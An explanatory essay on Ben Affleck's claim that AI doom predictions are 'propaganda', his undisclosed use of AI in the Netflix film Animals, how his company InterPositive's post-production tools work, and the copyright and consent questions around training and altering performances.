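# Ben Affleck on AI: its use in his film Animals and his claim that doom predictions are propaganda

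## What Affleck said and what he has at stake

Ben Affleck is an American actor, screenwriter and film director. He and his childhood friend Matt Damon won an Academy Award for writing *Good Will Hunting*, and he later directed *Argo*, which won the award for best picture. In 2022 he founded InterPositive, a company that makes artificial intelligence (AI) tools for film-makers, and in March 2026 he sold it to Netflix. That autumn Netflix released his thriller *Animals*. Shortly before the release, in an onstage interview in Los Angeles, Affleck said that he had used AI for many things in the film but declined to name them. He also dismissed predictions that AI will kill everyone or eliminate half of white-collar jobs as "propaganda".

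Most of the AI in dispute is generative AI, which is software that its makers train on many examples to produce new images, video, sound or text. ChatGPT is the familiar example for text. Other programs turn a typed request (a "prompt") into a short video. Affleck talks mainly about using AI in post-production, which is all the work on a film after shooting: editing, colour, sound and visual effects. Visual effects, or VFX, are images that artists make or alter at that stage. They include burning cities and dragons, but also many changes that viewers aren't supposed to notice, such as removing a stunt performer's wire or changing the view through a car window.

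### The conversation at Screentime

Lucas Shaw of Bloomberg, the financial news company, interviewed Affleck at Screentime, the company's entertainment business conference in Los Angeles. The interview took place on the night of Wednesday 30 September 2026, as Cheng reported in *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (2026). Many accounts put it in October because most of the press reports came out on 1 and 2 October.

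In *Animals*, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles and his wife must raise a ransom after kidnappers take their son, according to the synopsis in Netflix Tudum's *In Animals, Ben Affleck and Kerry Washington Face a Mysterious Threat* (2026). Affleck directed and co-wrote the film and plays the candidate, a part for which he had first enlisted Damon, according to Chitwood's *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’* (2026). The film has been on Netflix since 9 October 2026, and a release in some cinemas was planned for the same day, according to The Week's *‘Animals’: Ben Affleck’s much-awaited Netflix thriller* (2026).

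Affleck said he had used AI "for lots of things" in the film but would not name them. He was "a little bit hesitant to point out what they are" because people in his business are trying to "foster the illusion of reality". He said it would be like a magician opening the show by telling the audience where he has put the other rabbit and which spectator is working for him. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) and GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"* (2026) both took these remarks from The Hollywood Reporter, so their agreement does not independently confirm the wording. The refusal also drew notice, and Booth (2026) ended the headline of *'Animals': Ben Affleck Says He Used AI "For Lots Of Things"* with "But Won't Say What".

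Affleck then defended the film's use of AI, which he would not describe. He thought *Animals* "was a good example", he said, "because it's a very human movie". Booth and The A.V. Club both add "of how to use AI ethically" after "example", but in brackets, so an editor supplied those words. The addition is probably fair. The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026) quotes him telling Bloomberg that his whole effort with AI had been "to do something ethical", though that remark is about why he developed the tools. In the quotation about *Animals*, his argument is that the film is human, but a film can be very human in its story and performances whatever software its makers used on the background of a shot.

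He also described AI as "another form of computing", in keeping with the "longstanding series of technological improvements" in film and television. He did not list those improvements, but sound, colour and digital editing would be obvious examples. The phrase about computing matters because it is the second half of the sentence that made the news.

### What the word "propaganda" covered

The longer version of that sentence appears in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* (Fore, 2026), a Fortune article that links to Bloomberg's video. Affleck was describing how he expects people to change their minds about AI once they try it. At first, they see a "nebulous, abstract, terrifying alien". Voicing their fears, he said "It's going to kill us all, we're paperclips" and that it is going to "wipe out half of white-collar jobs", then ended the list with "all this propaganda".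 Later, he said, people "actually see what it is", which he described as another form of computing that "does tools".

Affleck applied the word "propaganda" to two predictions. One is human extinction, which he mentioned twice, because his reference to paperclips comes from a philosophers' thought experiment in which a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them, including people. The other is that AI will eliminate half of white-collar jobs, meaning office and professional work. He did not call every fear about AI propaganda, and he expressed fears of his own in the same article. He also did not deny, in that sentence, that some people will lose their jobs to AI. He did not say who was spreading the propaganda, so he may have meant the AI companies, their critics or the press.

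(The printed punctuation is slightly confusing here. Fore closes the inner quotation marks after "propaganda", as though the frightened people were themselves complaining of propaganda. The sense has to be that Affleck dropped the voice before the last three words and spoke them as his own verdict.)

Fore's headline was broader than Affleck's sentence. Fore had him calling the predictions "just propaganda", though the body of the article has "largely", and changed half of white-collar jobs to "jobs". Fore also added a second quotation to the headline, "In fact, more people technically are being employed". Affleck had said this about film crews, but a reader of the headline would take it as his evidence about jobs in general.

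Affleck implies in this sentence that people who use AI will stop fearing it because they will find that it is a tool. The argument is not strong as it stands. The people who predict extinction are mostly talking about systems much more capable than the ones film-makers use now. Using an AI editing program for a month without harm teaches someone about that program, but it is weak evidence about those systems. His argument is somewhat stronger for office jobs, because people can at least see what the tools do to their own work.

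Matt Damon, Affleck's closest colleague and a producer of *Animals*, does not share his confidence. Three weeks earlier, Damon had said that the possibility of AI wiping out humanity within the decade was something to lose sleep over, according to TMZ's *Matt Damon Says A.I. is 'Big Thing to Worry About'* (2026).

### Crews and classrooms

Affleck's remark about employment concerned the film business. He said AI is in use now "on films" with "the same number of people", or "technically" more, and that he had not seen anyone use it to "smash costs or do heinous things". He gave no figures and named no productions, at least in the words Fore quotes. He knows a number of film sets well, but his own experience cannot establish how far the claim holds for the industry, let alone for accountants and paralegals.

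Affleck's concerns were about young people. "I worry about my kids in school," he said. He mentioned a "30% rise" over three years in the number of As that colleges give, "learned helplessness" and "responsible use". In psychology, learned helplessness means that a person or animal has learned that effort makes no difference and stops trying. Affleck seems to have meant, more loosely, that students who can hand their work to a machine will come to depend on it. He treated the largest predicted harms as scare stories, but he worried about AI's effect on students, including his own children.

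### InterPositive and the sale to Netflix

Affleck founded InterPositive in 2022 and kept quiet about it. In *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?*, Barmack (2026) grouped him with Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt as Hollywood figures who had aligned themselves with campaigns for human creativity while starting AI companies. InterPositive's tools are for post-production. Palmeri (2026), in *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business*, lists colour adjustment, visual effects and the reframing of shots among their uses. Affleck said they "take out all the logistical, difficult, technical stuff" that gets in a film-maker's way (Michigan Public, *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company*, 2026).

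Netflix announced the purchase on Thursday 5 March 2026 without disclosing the price. Palmeri reported that Affleck became a senior adviser to Netflix, and his team of sixteen moved there too, according to No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s $600M Bet on AI*. That title gives a round figure of $600 million. The more exact figure, $587 million, comes from the trade paper Variety. Fore links to Variety's report and uses "reportedly" in the text but not in the photo caption, and The A.V. Club also gives the sum as fact. The figure is best treated as a reported price for the whole company, not as the amount Affleck himself received, since a founder seldom owns every share.

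Affleck appears to have less to gain now than he did a year ago, when he still had a company to sell. But he advises the buyer, Netflix, on AI, and *Animals* is a Netflix film. Artists Equity, the studio he founded with Damon and the investor Gerry Cardinale, made it in partnership with the other producers. At Screentime he also took Netflix's side on a matter unrelated to AI. Damon had said in January that the company urged film-makers to repeat the plot in dialogue for distracted viewers, and Affleck replied, according to Cheng's report, that he had never met anyone who had received "a note that idiotic". If audiences and film crews come to regard AI as an ordinary tool, Netflix benefits, and so does Affleck's reputation as the man who built a decent version of it. In August 2026, TIME's *Ben Affleck* (2026) placed him among the hundred most influential people in AI.

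A patent application that Affleck filed for his technology in 2024 seems at odds with the remark about smashing costs. It offered productions a 50 percent cut in their visual effects budgets, as The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* pointed out. Affleck almost certainly knew that saving money was part of the appeal, although an application is as much a sales pitch as a forecast, and cheaper effects may lead productions to use more effects rather than fewer artists.

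Affleck has a stake in the matter but can still be right, and he has seen more of AI on film sets than most people who write about it. His stake is a reason to want independent evidence, especially on subjects where he has no special experience.

### From "we're finished" to "another form of computing"

Affleck told Bloomberg that he "kind of had a heart attack" when he first saw what AI could do, and that he rang Damon to say they should make as many films as possible in the next few years "because we're finished". According to The News International, which relays the story, he then found that most models had learned from the work of people he knew, which made him uncomfortable. He also doubted that it was "a viable business". So he spent eight months shooting his own footage and training models on it. He told this story years later, after the company had been sold, and in it he moves neatly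 from fear to understanding, much like the change he expects of everybody else in the "propaganda" sentence.

His best-known early statement dates from November 2024, at CNBC's Delivering Alpha investor conference. He argued there that AI has no taste and so would not replace human beings in making films, as Berger reported in *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’* (2024). He called it a "craftsman at best". No Film School quotes him as saying it could write "imitative verse that sounds Elizabethan", but not Shakespeare. He was less optimistic about the prospects of visual effects workers. People heard this as the view of an actor and director with an unusually good grasp of the subject, not knowing that he had owned an AI company for two years.

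The same was true in January 2026, when he and Damon went on Joe Rogan's podcast to promote another Netflix film, *The Rip*. Affleck said AI writes badly because "by its nature it goes to the mean, to the average". The technology writer Siegler thought the point about the average was fair but the dismissal too sweeping. Affleck also scorned the idea that AI would make films "from whole cloth like Tilly Norwood", a computer-made character whose creators present it as an actress. Fox News reported that he instead expected AI to be a "tool" for "all the places that are expensive and burdensome". TechRadar's *‘I can’t stand what it writes’* named editing as one such place. In March, Netflix announced that it was buying InterPositive.

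In October, after Screentime, he explained his terms more fully to The Hollywood Reporter, and the site Film-News reprinted his comments in *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI* (2026). He said he would not use a model trained on copyrighted work or his peers' work. He wanted the technology to be controlled by companies that have signed contracts with the guilds, Hollywood's unions of actors, writers and directors, because he trusts them more than technology platforms to ask permission and to pay. He said the tools were "not about making fake people or replacing anybody, ever". He also gave another reason for concealing what the AI did, which is that if viewers can tell, "you've ruined it", as with any bad visual effect.

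Since 2024, Affleck has consistently maintained that nobody will type in a request and get back a film that people want to watch. His reticence about *Animals* didn't last. Chitwood interviewed him for TheWrap a few days before the release, and the article, published on 9 October, is billed as covering, among other subjects, "what he used AI for in his kidnapping thriller".

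## What AI can do in a film, and what is known about Animals

A director who has "used AI" may have had software erase a safety wire from one shot or recreate a dead actor for a role. Affleck's phrase "lots of things" could cover almost anything between the two. The uses below are ordered roughly from those that change little of the filmed picture to those that need no filming and no actor. Scriptwriting comes last because it doesn't involve the picture.

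### From wire removal to scriptwriting

The most basic use of AI in film is cleaning footage and tracking what moves in it. Before an artist can put a new sky behind an actor, somebody has to separate the actor from the old sky, which traditionally means tracing the actor's outline frame by frame, usually at 24 frames for each second of film. This is called rotoscoping, and AI does it far more efficiently, according to an article on post-production from Duke Sanford, Duke University's school of public policy. Effects artists also use machine learning inside ordinary computer-generated imagery, for instance to reduce distortions in motion-capture data, and the two technologies are getting hard to tell apart, according to the same article. Some of these uses began before the public knew about them, and a director could sincerely deny using AI in a film that contains a good deal of it.

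Relighting changes how light seems to fall on something the camera recorded. Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Bringing Digital Light to Live-Action Filmmaking*, gives the example of a heroine facing a fire-breathing dragon. Her armour, sword and face should shine in the light of its breath, but there is no dragon or fire on set. Andrew Gordon and Natali Chavez of the University of Southern California are exploring AI-assisted methods that would let a first-time film-maker create such scenes. Replacing the background goes further, because the finished picture shows the actors in a place where they never stood.

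A generated shot may have no filmed original. *The American Experiment*, a Netflix documentary series about the founding of the United States, uses AI in its crowds, battle sequences and establishing shots (the wide views that show where a scene takes place), according to GamesRadar+'s *Netflix admits to using GenAI* (2026). A generated shot can look convincing on its own and still fail in the edit, because the actor's coat, the weather and the direction of movement have to match the shots on either side. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), a survey of recent AI-driven films, focuses on the difficulty of keeping characters, style and motion consistent.

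AI can also alter a real performer's work. Andy Serkis, who is directing the *Lord of the Rings* film *The Hunt for Gollum*, has said that AI does "some of the de-aging" in it, according to GamesRadar+. Matt Damon raised a more intrusive possibility on Joe Rogan's podcast while recalling a scene in *The Smashing Machine* in which Dwayne Johnson drew on a traumatic experience. Damon allowed that software could learn Johnson's face and move it into other expressions, but he was scornful of the idea, TechRadar reports. A digital replica, a computer-made likeness of a real performer's face, body or voice, can go beyond adjusting a performance. *The AI revolution* (Guzmán, 2026) gives the example of an AI-generated version of the late actor Val Kilmer.

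A synthetic performer looks like a human actor but depicts no real person. A well-known example is Tilly Norwood, the computer-made "actress" whom Affleck dismissed on the same podcast.

Affleck has said he can't stand what AI writes. In 2024 he said that language models are "just cross-pollinating things that exist" (Fortune, 2024). He co-wrote *Animals*, and given these views, it would be surprising if he had used a chatbot to help with the script.

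### How InterPositive's tools work

Affleck described the technology in March 2026 in *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Netflix's announcement of the purchase. He was uncomfortable about whose work the existing models had learned from, and he also found them technically inadequate. He wrote that film-makers needed tools that could represent things like lens distortion or the way light shifts across a scene.

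So the company began by shooting its own training data. Affleck and a small team filmed on a "controlled soundstage" set up like a full production. Human actors performed, according to the newsletter FutureParty, which quotes the trade paper Deadline. On a soundstage, the crew can record the details of each shot, including the lens, the position of the lamps and the actor's distance from the camera. Video from the internet rarely comes with that information.

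The footage must then be labelled, because a model can learn what "a low angle on a long lens" looks like only if the examples carry such descriptions. Writing them by hand for a large collection would take too long. In December 2025 the US patent office granted InterPositive a patent, with Affleck as the inventor, on a "captioner", a model that writes the descriptions itself. *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company* (Follows, 2026), based on a reading of all 68 pages, describes how it works. The system takes video clips that already have some description, extracts individual frames, converts them into a form that a model can process, and pairs them with labels. From these the captioner learns to recognise the focal length of the lens, the movement and angle of the camera, how much of the picture is in focus, and when one object blocks another. It also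 learns to recognise parallax, the effect that makes near things seem to move past faster than distant ones when the camera moves.

Affleck went to this trouble because he wanted a vocabulary that directors and cinematographers already used. *Video Production with Generative AI*, an article in the journal of a society of film and television engineers, makes the related argument that people get good results from video models only if they know the basic visual language of cinematography. A model trained on properly labelled footage is more likely to respond to that language.

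Follows finds the patent reassuring, and suspects only the most ardent opponents of AI would object to software that describes real footage. He is probably right about the captioner, but describing footage is also preparation for generating it, and Affleck has other patents that go further. One of them, US 12,322,036, covers training models on video matched with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, so that a model has information about where objects are in three dimensions. Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026) reproduces the patent's main claim, which ends with the aim of "enhancing realism and quality of generated video content".

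The same page reproduces an examiner's decision on a further application, which now belongs to Netflix. The application describes adding "synthetic data" (computer-made practice material) to the training, along with annotated footage from real productions. The examiner rejected every remaining claim, finding that earlier work made the idea obvious. The examiner was judging novelty, not whether the method works. A patent filing records what an inventor wants to own, so it is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about what the finished software does.

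After this general training, a production fits the model to its own film or show by feeding in its dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting. TheWrap calls the result a "mini-model". "You are building a model from your own material," Affleck said, as quoted by Jon Peddie Research. The editor or effects artist can then correct colour, relight a shot, change a background or fill in a missing shot in the style of the existing footage, according to FutureParty. In a video that accompanied the announcement, Affleck also listed removing wires from stunts, Michigan Public reported.

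It is less clear whether what the tool learns on one film is used on others. Affleck has said that the film-maker has the model and controls it, which suggests that the learning stays with the production. Yet Palmeri reported that the tool "learns as it goes", and the rejected application covers updating a model's parameters with feedback from actual productions. Both could be true if the tool improves only within one production, a limit that directors may want in writing so that rivals don't benefit from their dailies.

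Affleck wrote that the team had "built in restraints to protect creative intent", but he didn't list them or explain what happens when a user asks for something they forbid. He also said that the company had ended up with models "focused on filmmaking techniques — rather than performances". That describes the models' purpose, but leaves unclear whether the software blocks any change to an actor's face or just wasn't designed to make one.

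### A missing reverse angle

Suppose a crew is filming a couple arguing across a kitchen table. They film a wide shot of both people, then the wife over her husband's shoulder, but lose the location before they can film the husband from the opposite side. The editor later finds that the scene needs that shot, called the reverse angle, to show the husband listening. Without it, the editor can stay on the wife or cut back to the wide shot, or the producers can pay for the actors and the kitchen again.

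The details of how InterPositive's software would handle this are partly guesswork, but the method implies roughly these steps. The production has already put its dailies into the model, so the mini-model has examples of the kitchen, the husband, the lighting and the lens. The editor marks the gap in the scene and specifies a view from the wife's side of the table, including the distance and the length in seconds. The software generates a shot, which people then have to check. The husband must look towards where his wife is sitting. Because the camera has turned, the light from the window must come from the other side of the frame. A glass that was half empty a moment ago must still be half empty. If the shot is wrong, the editor tries again or gives up.

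How much the software must generate depends on what the cameras recorded. If the wide shot includes the wall behind the husband, the model can copy it, and if not, the model has to make one up. Few people would mind an invented wall, or an invented shot of a hand on a door handle. More might object to an invented close-up of the husband listening, because it would contain acting, perhaps a look of guilt, that the actor never did.

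Affleck says the software can "get a shot you missed" and that it is about techniques, not performances. Those claims are compatible if the missed shot is of a door handle, but hard to reconcile if it is of an actor's face. Founded also quotes him as saying that people wrongly think of AI as "making something from nothing". The film's own footage does limit what the software can plausibly produce, unlike a request typed into a general video program, but a reverse angle generated from that footage is still a shot that nobody filmed.

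### Whether a larger model lies underneath

TheWrap describes a model that InterPositive trained on its own footage and a mini-model for each film. Both could be built on a large general video model that someone else trained. Fitting a general model to particular material is routine. VFX Voice, the magazine of the Visual Effects Society, describes artists doing it with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

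A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves these tables unchanged and trains two much thinner ones, and the software adds the product of the two to the original. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of thin tables, each eight numbers across, holds about 65,000, or 0.4 percent as many. Because there are so few numbers to train, and the model has already learned from other people's video how faces, streets and water behave, a modest amount of footage can be enough to teach it the look of one film.

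It is not publicly known whether InterPositive built on such a model. In the announcement, Affleck describes "deliberately smaller datasets and models" and doesn't mention a larger one. In October he said he wouldn't use anything trained on copyrighted work, which would rule out most well-known general models if he meant every component. But eight months of soundstage footage shows very little of the world. A model trained only on that might relight a face very well but handle a wet street at night poorly, unless the crew had already filmed that street. The answer matters for judging whether the training is fair to other artists and how much the tools can invent.

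Outsiders can't easily settle the question by testing the software themselves. Netflix has no plans to sell it, at least for now, according to No Film School, although Affleck said in the announcement that he looked forward to giving the "broader creative community" access.

### What is known about *Animals*

Affleck spoke about the film at Screentime, and about his approach to AI with The Hollywood Reporter later that week. In those two conversations he stated the following:

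- He used AI for "lots of things" in the film.
- Netflix offers its film-makers the tools as an option. He paraphrased the offer as "Do you want to try this?", in the remarks that *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI* reprinted.
- The tools are a "discrete set" for post-production. His promise that they are not for making fake people also concerned the tools in general, and not particular shots in *Animals*.

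Reporters inferred or added more:

- The tools were InterPositive's. The A.V. Club took this to be obvious, since a businessman who had sold his technology to Netflix would naturally use it in his next Netflix film.
- The work took place in post-production. The News International wrote this into its paraphrase, whereas GamesRadar+ wrote "during production". Affleck's quoted words were only "in that movie".
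- He didn't simply type prompts. GamesRadar+ attached this to his remark about the film being a good example, though he has said much the same about his tools elsewhere.

All of these are likely. Netflix was already using InterPositive's technology on some of its own productions by the time of the sale in March, according to The A.V. Club. But films often use several effects companies, each with its own software, so InterPositive's tools may have done only some of the AI work on *Animals*.

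Neither conversation answers the questions that a curious viewer, or an actor, would ask:

- Which shots did AI change or create, and how long do they last?
- Did it alter any performer's face, body or voice?
- Are any of the extras computer-made?
- Did the production train a mini-model on its own dailies?
- How much time or money did it save?

The question about extras is fair because, as The A.V. Club noted, Affleck's 2024 patent application offered large savings on background actors as well as on effects. Saving much on background actors is hard without hiring fewer of them or making some by computer. He may have since dropped the idea, or he may not count a distant figure in a crowd as a fake person.

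Chitwood's interview for TheWrap is billed as covering the subject and may contain some of the answers. Affleck's refusal at Screentime therefore looks more like reluctance to give things away before people had seen the film than a fixed policy of not answering.

### Netflix's 300 titles

Netflix uses AI in many titles besides *Animals*. On 16 July 2026 the company told its shareholders that it had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles so far that year. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that most of the work was in post-production, though Netflix now uses the technology at every stage from the first concept to delivery. As live-action examples, the company named *Glory* (India), *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* (Brazil) and *The American Experiment*, where it had used AI to make enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots.

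The figure of 300 measures how widely Netflix uses AI but gives little indication of how much. The announcement sets no minimum, so a drama in which AI tidied one background might count the same as a series with long AI-generated battles. The figure also doesn't show how many of the titles used InterPositive's tools. Netflix has other AI projects, including an animation group called INKubator, which its job listings described as "GenAI-native". After Lang's publication reported on the listings, Netflix said it saw the group as an "artist-led animation incubator".

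Netflix also claimed in its letter, as quoted by GamesRadar+, that the tools deliver "higher quality output more quickly and at a lower cost than traditional methods". Ted Sarandos, one of its two chief executives, told investors on the call that *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", which he said took half the time and half the money that other available methods would have needed. The year before, he had said that an effects sequence in the Argentine series *The Eternaut* was finished ten times faster than usual.

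Netflix presented these figures about its own work to current and potential shareholders, so it had reason to mention its best results. The published accounts don't explain how it calculated them. The range from two to ten times as fast suggests that the gain depends heavily on the kind of shot. Rotoscoping and crowd work are slow by hand, though, so software that automates much of the labour probably does save time.

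However, Sarandos added that in many cases the productions would otherwise have left these shots out, because they couldn't have afforded them or finished them in time. This complicates the claim about cost. Making a battle scene at half the cost saves money for a production that would have filmed it anyway, but for one that would have gone without it, the scene is an extra expense that buys a better-looking series. Netflix's 300 titles probably include both kinds of case, but the letter doesn't separate them. The effect on visual effects crews depends a good deal on which is more common.

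Even if AI halved the price of certain shots, a film's whole budget would fall by a smaller proportion. Affleck's patent application projected savings of "at least 10% to 20%" on below-the-line costs, which cover nearly everything except the writers, directors, producers and on-screen cast, according to Moneywise, citing Deadline's reading of the application. The 50 percent cut he offered applied only to visual effects. Sarandos's figure for *The American Experiment* is in line with that offer, but it covers one series, and Netflix has not said whether InterPositive's tools contributed to it.

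Other film-makers have been more exact than Affleck was at Screentime. Danny Boyle has said that his upcoming Netflix film contains "about 30 seconds" of AI, according to GamesRadar+. Affleck's phrase "lots of things" is too vague to show whether the amount in *Animals* is closer to Boyle's 30 seconds or to the documentary's 17 minutes.

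## What would make the use of AI in a film ethical

Affleck's reason for calling *Animals* a good example, that it is "a very human movie", is hard to test, but he has been more specific elsewhere. In the March announcement from Netflix, he promised models of technique rather than performance, and creative decisions that stay with artists. In October he set terms for training data, performers and the companies in charge, in the interview with The Hollywood Reporter that AsiaOne's *Ben Affleck explains his 'really simple' approach to using AI* (2026) quotes at length. He never presented these as a list, but as tests for a film they come to roughly this:

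- Every model that worked on the film learned only from material whose makers had agreed to it.
- The film contains no fake people, and the software replaced nobody who would otherwise have worked on it.
- Artists made the creative decisions.
- The companies that hold the tools have signed contracts with the guilds.

### Permission to train

Affleck said he wouldn't use anything that had learned from "any work that is copywritten [copyrighted]". He must mean other people's work, used without permission, because US copyright covers almost any footage from the moment someone records it, including the scenes InterPositive shot for itself and the dailies of *Animals*. He also ruled out learning from a peer or "somebody that I look up to", and said his company made its own dataset so that the technology "wouldn't have to be extractive".

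On a Hollywood film, the studio usually owns everything that the cinematographer, the designers and the actors contribute, so Netflix could train a model on the dailies of its older films without their permission. That would probably satisfy copyright law but fail Affleck's test, if he means what he says about peers. The scenario is plausible, since the rejected patent application that Netflix now owns describes training on footage from real productions. The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, argues that the industry's real fight over AI is about this kind of control, including who owns the data and who gets paid.

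Meaningful consent would require the company to tell people beforehand what the model is for, let them refuse without losing the job, and settle whether their footage may also train later models. Consent is hard to withdraw after training because the model doesn't store each clip separately, so reliably removing one person's contribution means training the model again without it. The company could pay people a day's wage, a licence fee or a share of what the tool earns. The actors on InterPositive's soundstage helped make what Netflix later bought, but Affleck doesn't say in the announcement what terms they worked under.

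A small purpose-made dataset makes all this manageable, because the company can keep a signed contract for everyone who appears in it. A company that gathers video from the web often can't find the people it would have to ask. But a small dataset may not be enough. In March, TheWrap doubted whether InterPositive's model was powerful enough to do what the company promised, and Netflix's technology chief, Elizabeth Stone, conceded that it wasn't yet a "ready to go tool for every production". If a model trained only on contracted footage falls short, the obvious remedy is to add material from elsewhere.

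### What US courts have decided

Companies that train AI on other people's work without permission usually rely on fair use, a doctrine in US law that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. They are more lenient when the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose.

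Two federal judges in California applied this to generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta, largely because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. A third judge, in Delaware, had already ruled against Ross Intelligence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Fair Use Triangle* (2025) counted two decisions for fair use and one against as of October 2025.

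Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion and that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had already found the training itself lawful, and the remaining claims concerned the pirated copies.

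On 29 September 2026, the day before Affleck's interview, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling against Ross. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the first US appeals decision on AI training and fair use. Ross had trained a legal search engine on "headnotes", short summaries of points of law written by editors for Westlaw, a rival service. Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* reports that the court considered training only an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

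The decision may have little effect on film. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, wrote that the case differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because Ross's software generated nothing new, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The nearest equivalent in film would be a company that trained AI on an effects studio's finished shots to sell software that produces the same effects.

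A larger case was awaiting a decision in November 2026. Authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. The judge, Sidney Stein, has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The actors' and writers' guilds support the plaintiffs. Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, support OpenAI. So does the US government, whose brief is among the twenty that OpenAI has cited, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

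Part of that dispute concerns whether asking permission is practical. The law professor Matthew Sag says in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that it isn't practical at the scale of the internet. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies in its brief that "robust" markets in training licences already exist. The talent agency CAA argued that such licences are workable, in a brief that Cate Blanchett and Steven Soderbergh joined. Both sides could be right, since nobody can license the whole internet, but a company can license or film enough material to train software on lenses and lighting. If InterPositive's tools work as well as Affleck says, they are some evidence that useful film software doesn't need to be trained on everybody's work. They are much weaker evidence that the same is true of chatbots, which have to cover nearly every subject.

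A company may win on fair use even if it took people's work without asking, which is what Affleck objects to. So none of these cases can settle whether his standard is right.

### Asteria, Moonvalley and Adobe

Bryn Mooser, who runs Asteria, an AI studio he founded with the actress Natasha Lyonne, told TheWrap that Netflix's purchase of InterPositive was "a good move". Asteria's partner, the AI company Moonvalley, markets its video model, Marey, as trained only on licensed footage. Marey can generate a clip from a typed request, the kind of film-making Affleck says he wants no part of. A film made with Marey could pass his test on training but fail his test on fake people.

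Asteria was criticised even though it used a model trained on licensed material. In 2025 Lyonne announced that she would direct *Uncanny Valley*, a film mixing live action with AI images, and the reaction online was hostile. Many of the critics objected to AI images in a film whether or not the training material was licensed. Another problem with licences is that the seller may be a stock library or a studio rather than the person who shot the material.

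Adobe's experience shows why such claims shouldn't be taken on trust. The company trained Firefly, its image generator, mostly on its own stock library and sold it as safe for commercial use. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 percent of the training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney. InterPositive's rejected patent application also proposed adding synthetic data. That would be fine if the data came from ordinary computer graphics, but data from a general video model would indirectly bring in other people's work.

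### Touching up a performance and changing it

Affleck's promise of "techniques — rather than performances" is hard to reconcile with what he said in Netflix's video that March. TheWrap quotes him as saying that the tool would not impose "a new set of reactions" on a character because it is "trained on the character that the actor has already built". So the mini-model for each film does learn from the acting, and this doesn't prevent it from inventing reactions the actor never gave. If an actor weeps in three scenes, the model could use those scenes to make him weep in a fourth that he chose to play dry-eyed.

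One possible test is whether the actor ever did what the audience sees. Removing a wire would pass, as would the old editing trick of borrowing a worried glance from another take, because the actor gave that glance. Using software to lift the corner of his mouth would fail, as would the kind of facial modification that TechRadar reports other film-makers already use to create expressions.

But stunt doubles and dubbed voices fail that test too, and few actors regard them as a violation, because they know about the double and their contracts allow for it. Consent seems to matter more than authenticity. A stricter and more useful rule would require that the performer has seen the specific change and was free to refuse it. A general clause signed before shooting is weaker consent, because nobody knows yet which scenes it will cover.

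Relighting is a harder case because a shadow over an actor's eyes can make him look guilty even though the software hasn't changed his face. Cinematographers often do this on set, but the actor is there and can adjust his performance to it.

As the lead in *Animals*, Affleck could approve any change to his own face, but not to Kerry Washington's or the extras'. If "fake people" includes distant figures, even one computer-generated crowd would fail the test.

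### The employee who would have done the work

The A.V. Club objected that the tools do post-production work "that a well-trained employee might otherwise be willing to do" for money and benefits. Newsshooter, a trade site for camera crews, also thought Netflix would struggle to show that the software won't replace many people. The objection clearly holds against the promise of not "replacing anybody, ever", because people are paid to paint wires out of shots.

 

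Affleck has said much the same. In 2024 he remarked that he wouldn't want to be in the visual effects business because it was "in trouble", and that falling costs would "hammer" it. Govaere bases the essay *Ben Affleck Is Right About AI. That Is the Problem* on that remark. Govaere accepts that Affleck sincerely wants to protect writers, actors and directors, but argues that he protects the people audiences already honour while exposing those they never see. Artists who remove wires and relight shots use and develop judgment, even though the work looks like drudgery to a director. If software takes over the simplest shots, beginners lose the work that would have taught them to see what is wrong with an image.

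A narrower promise might still hold, that the software was used only for shots the production couldn't otherwise have afforded. The producers could check this for a single film by comparing effects companies' bids for the work with what the production finally paid them and how many people's time that covered.

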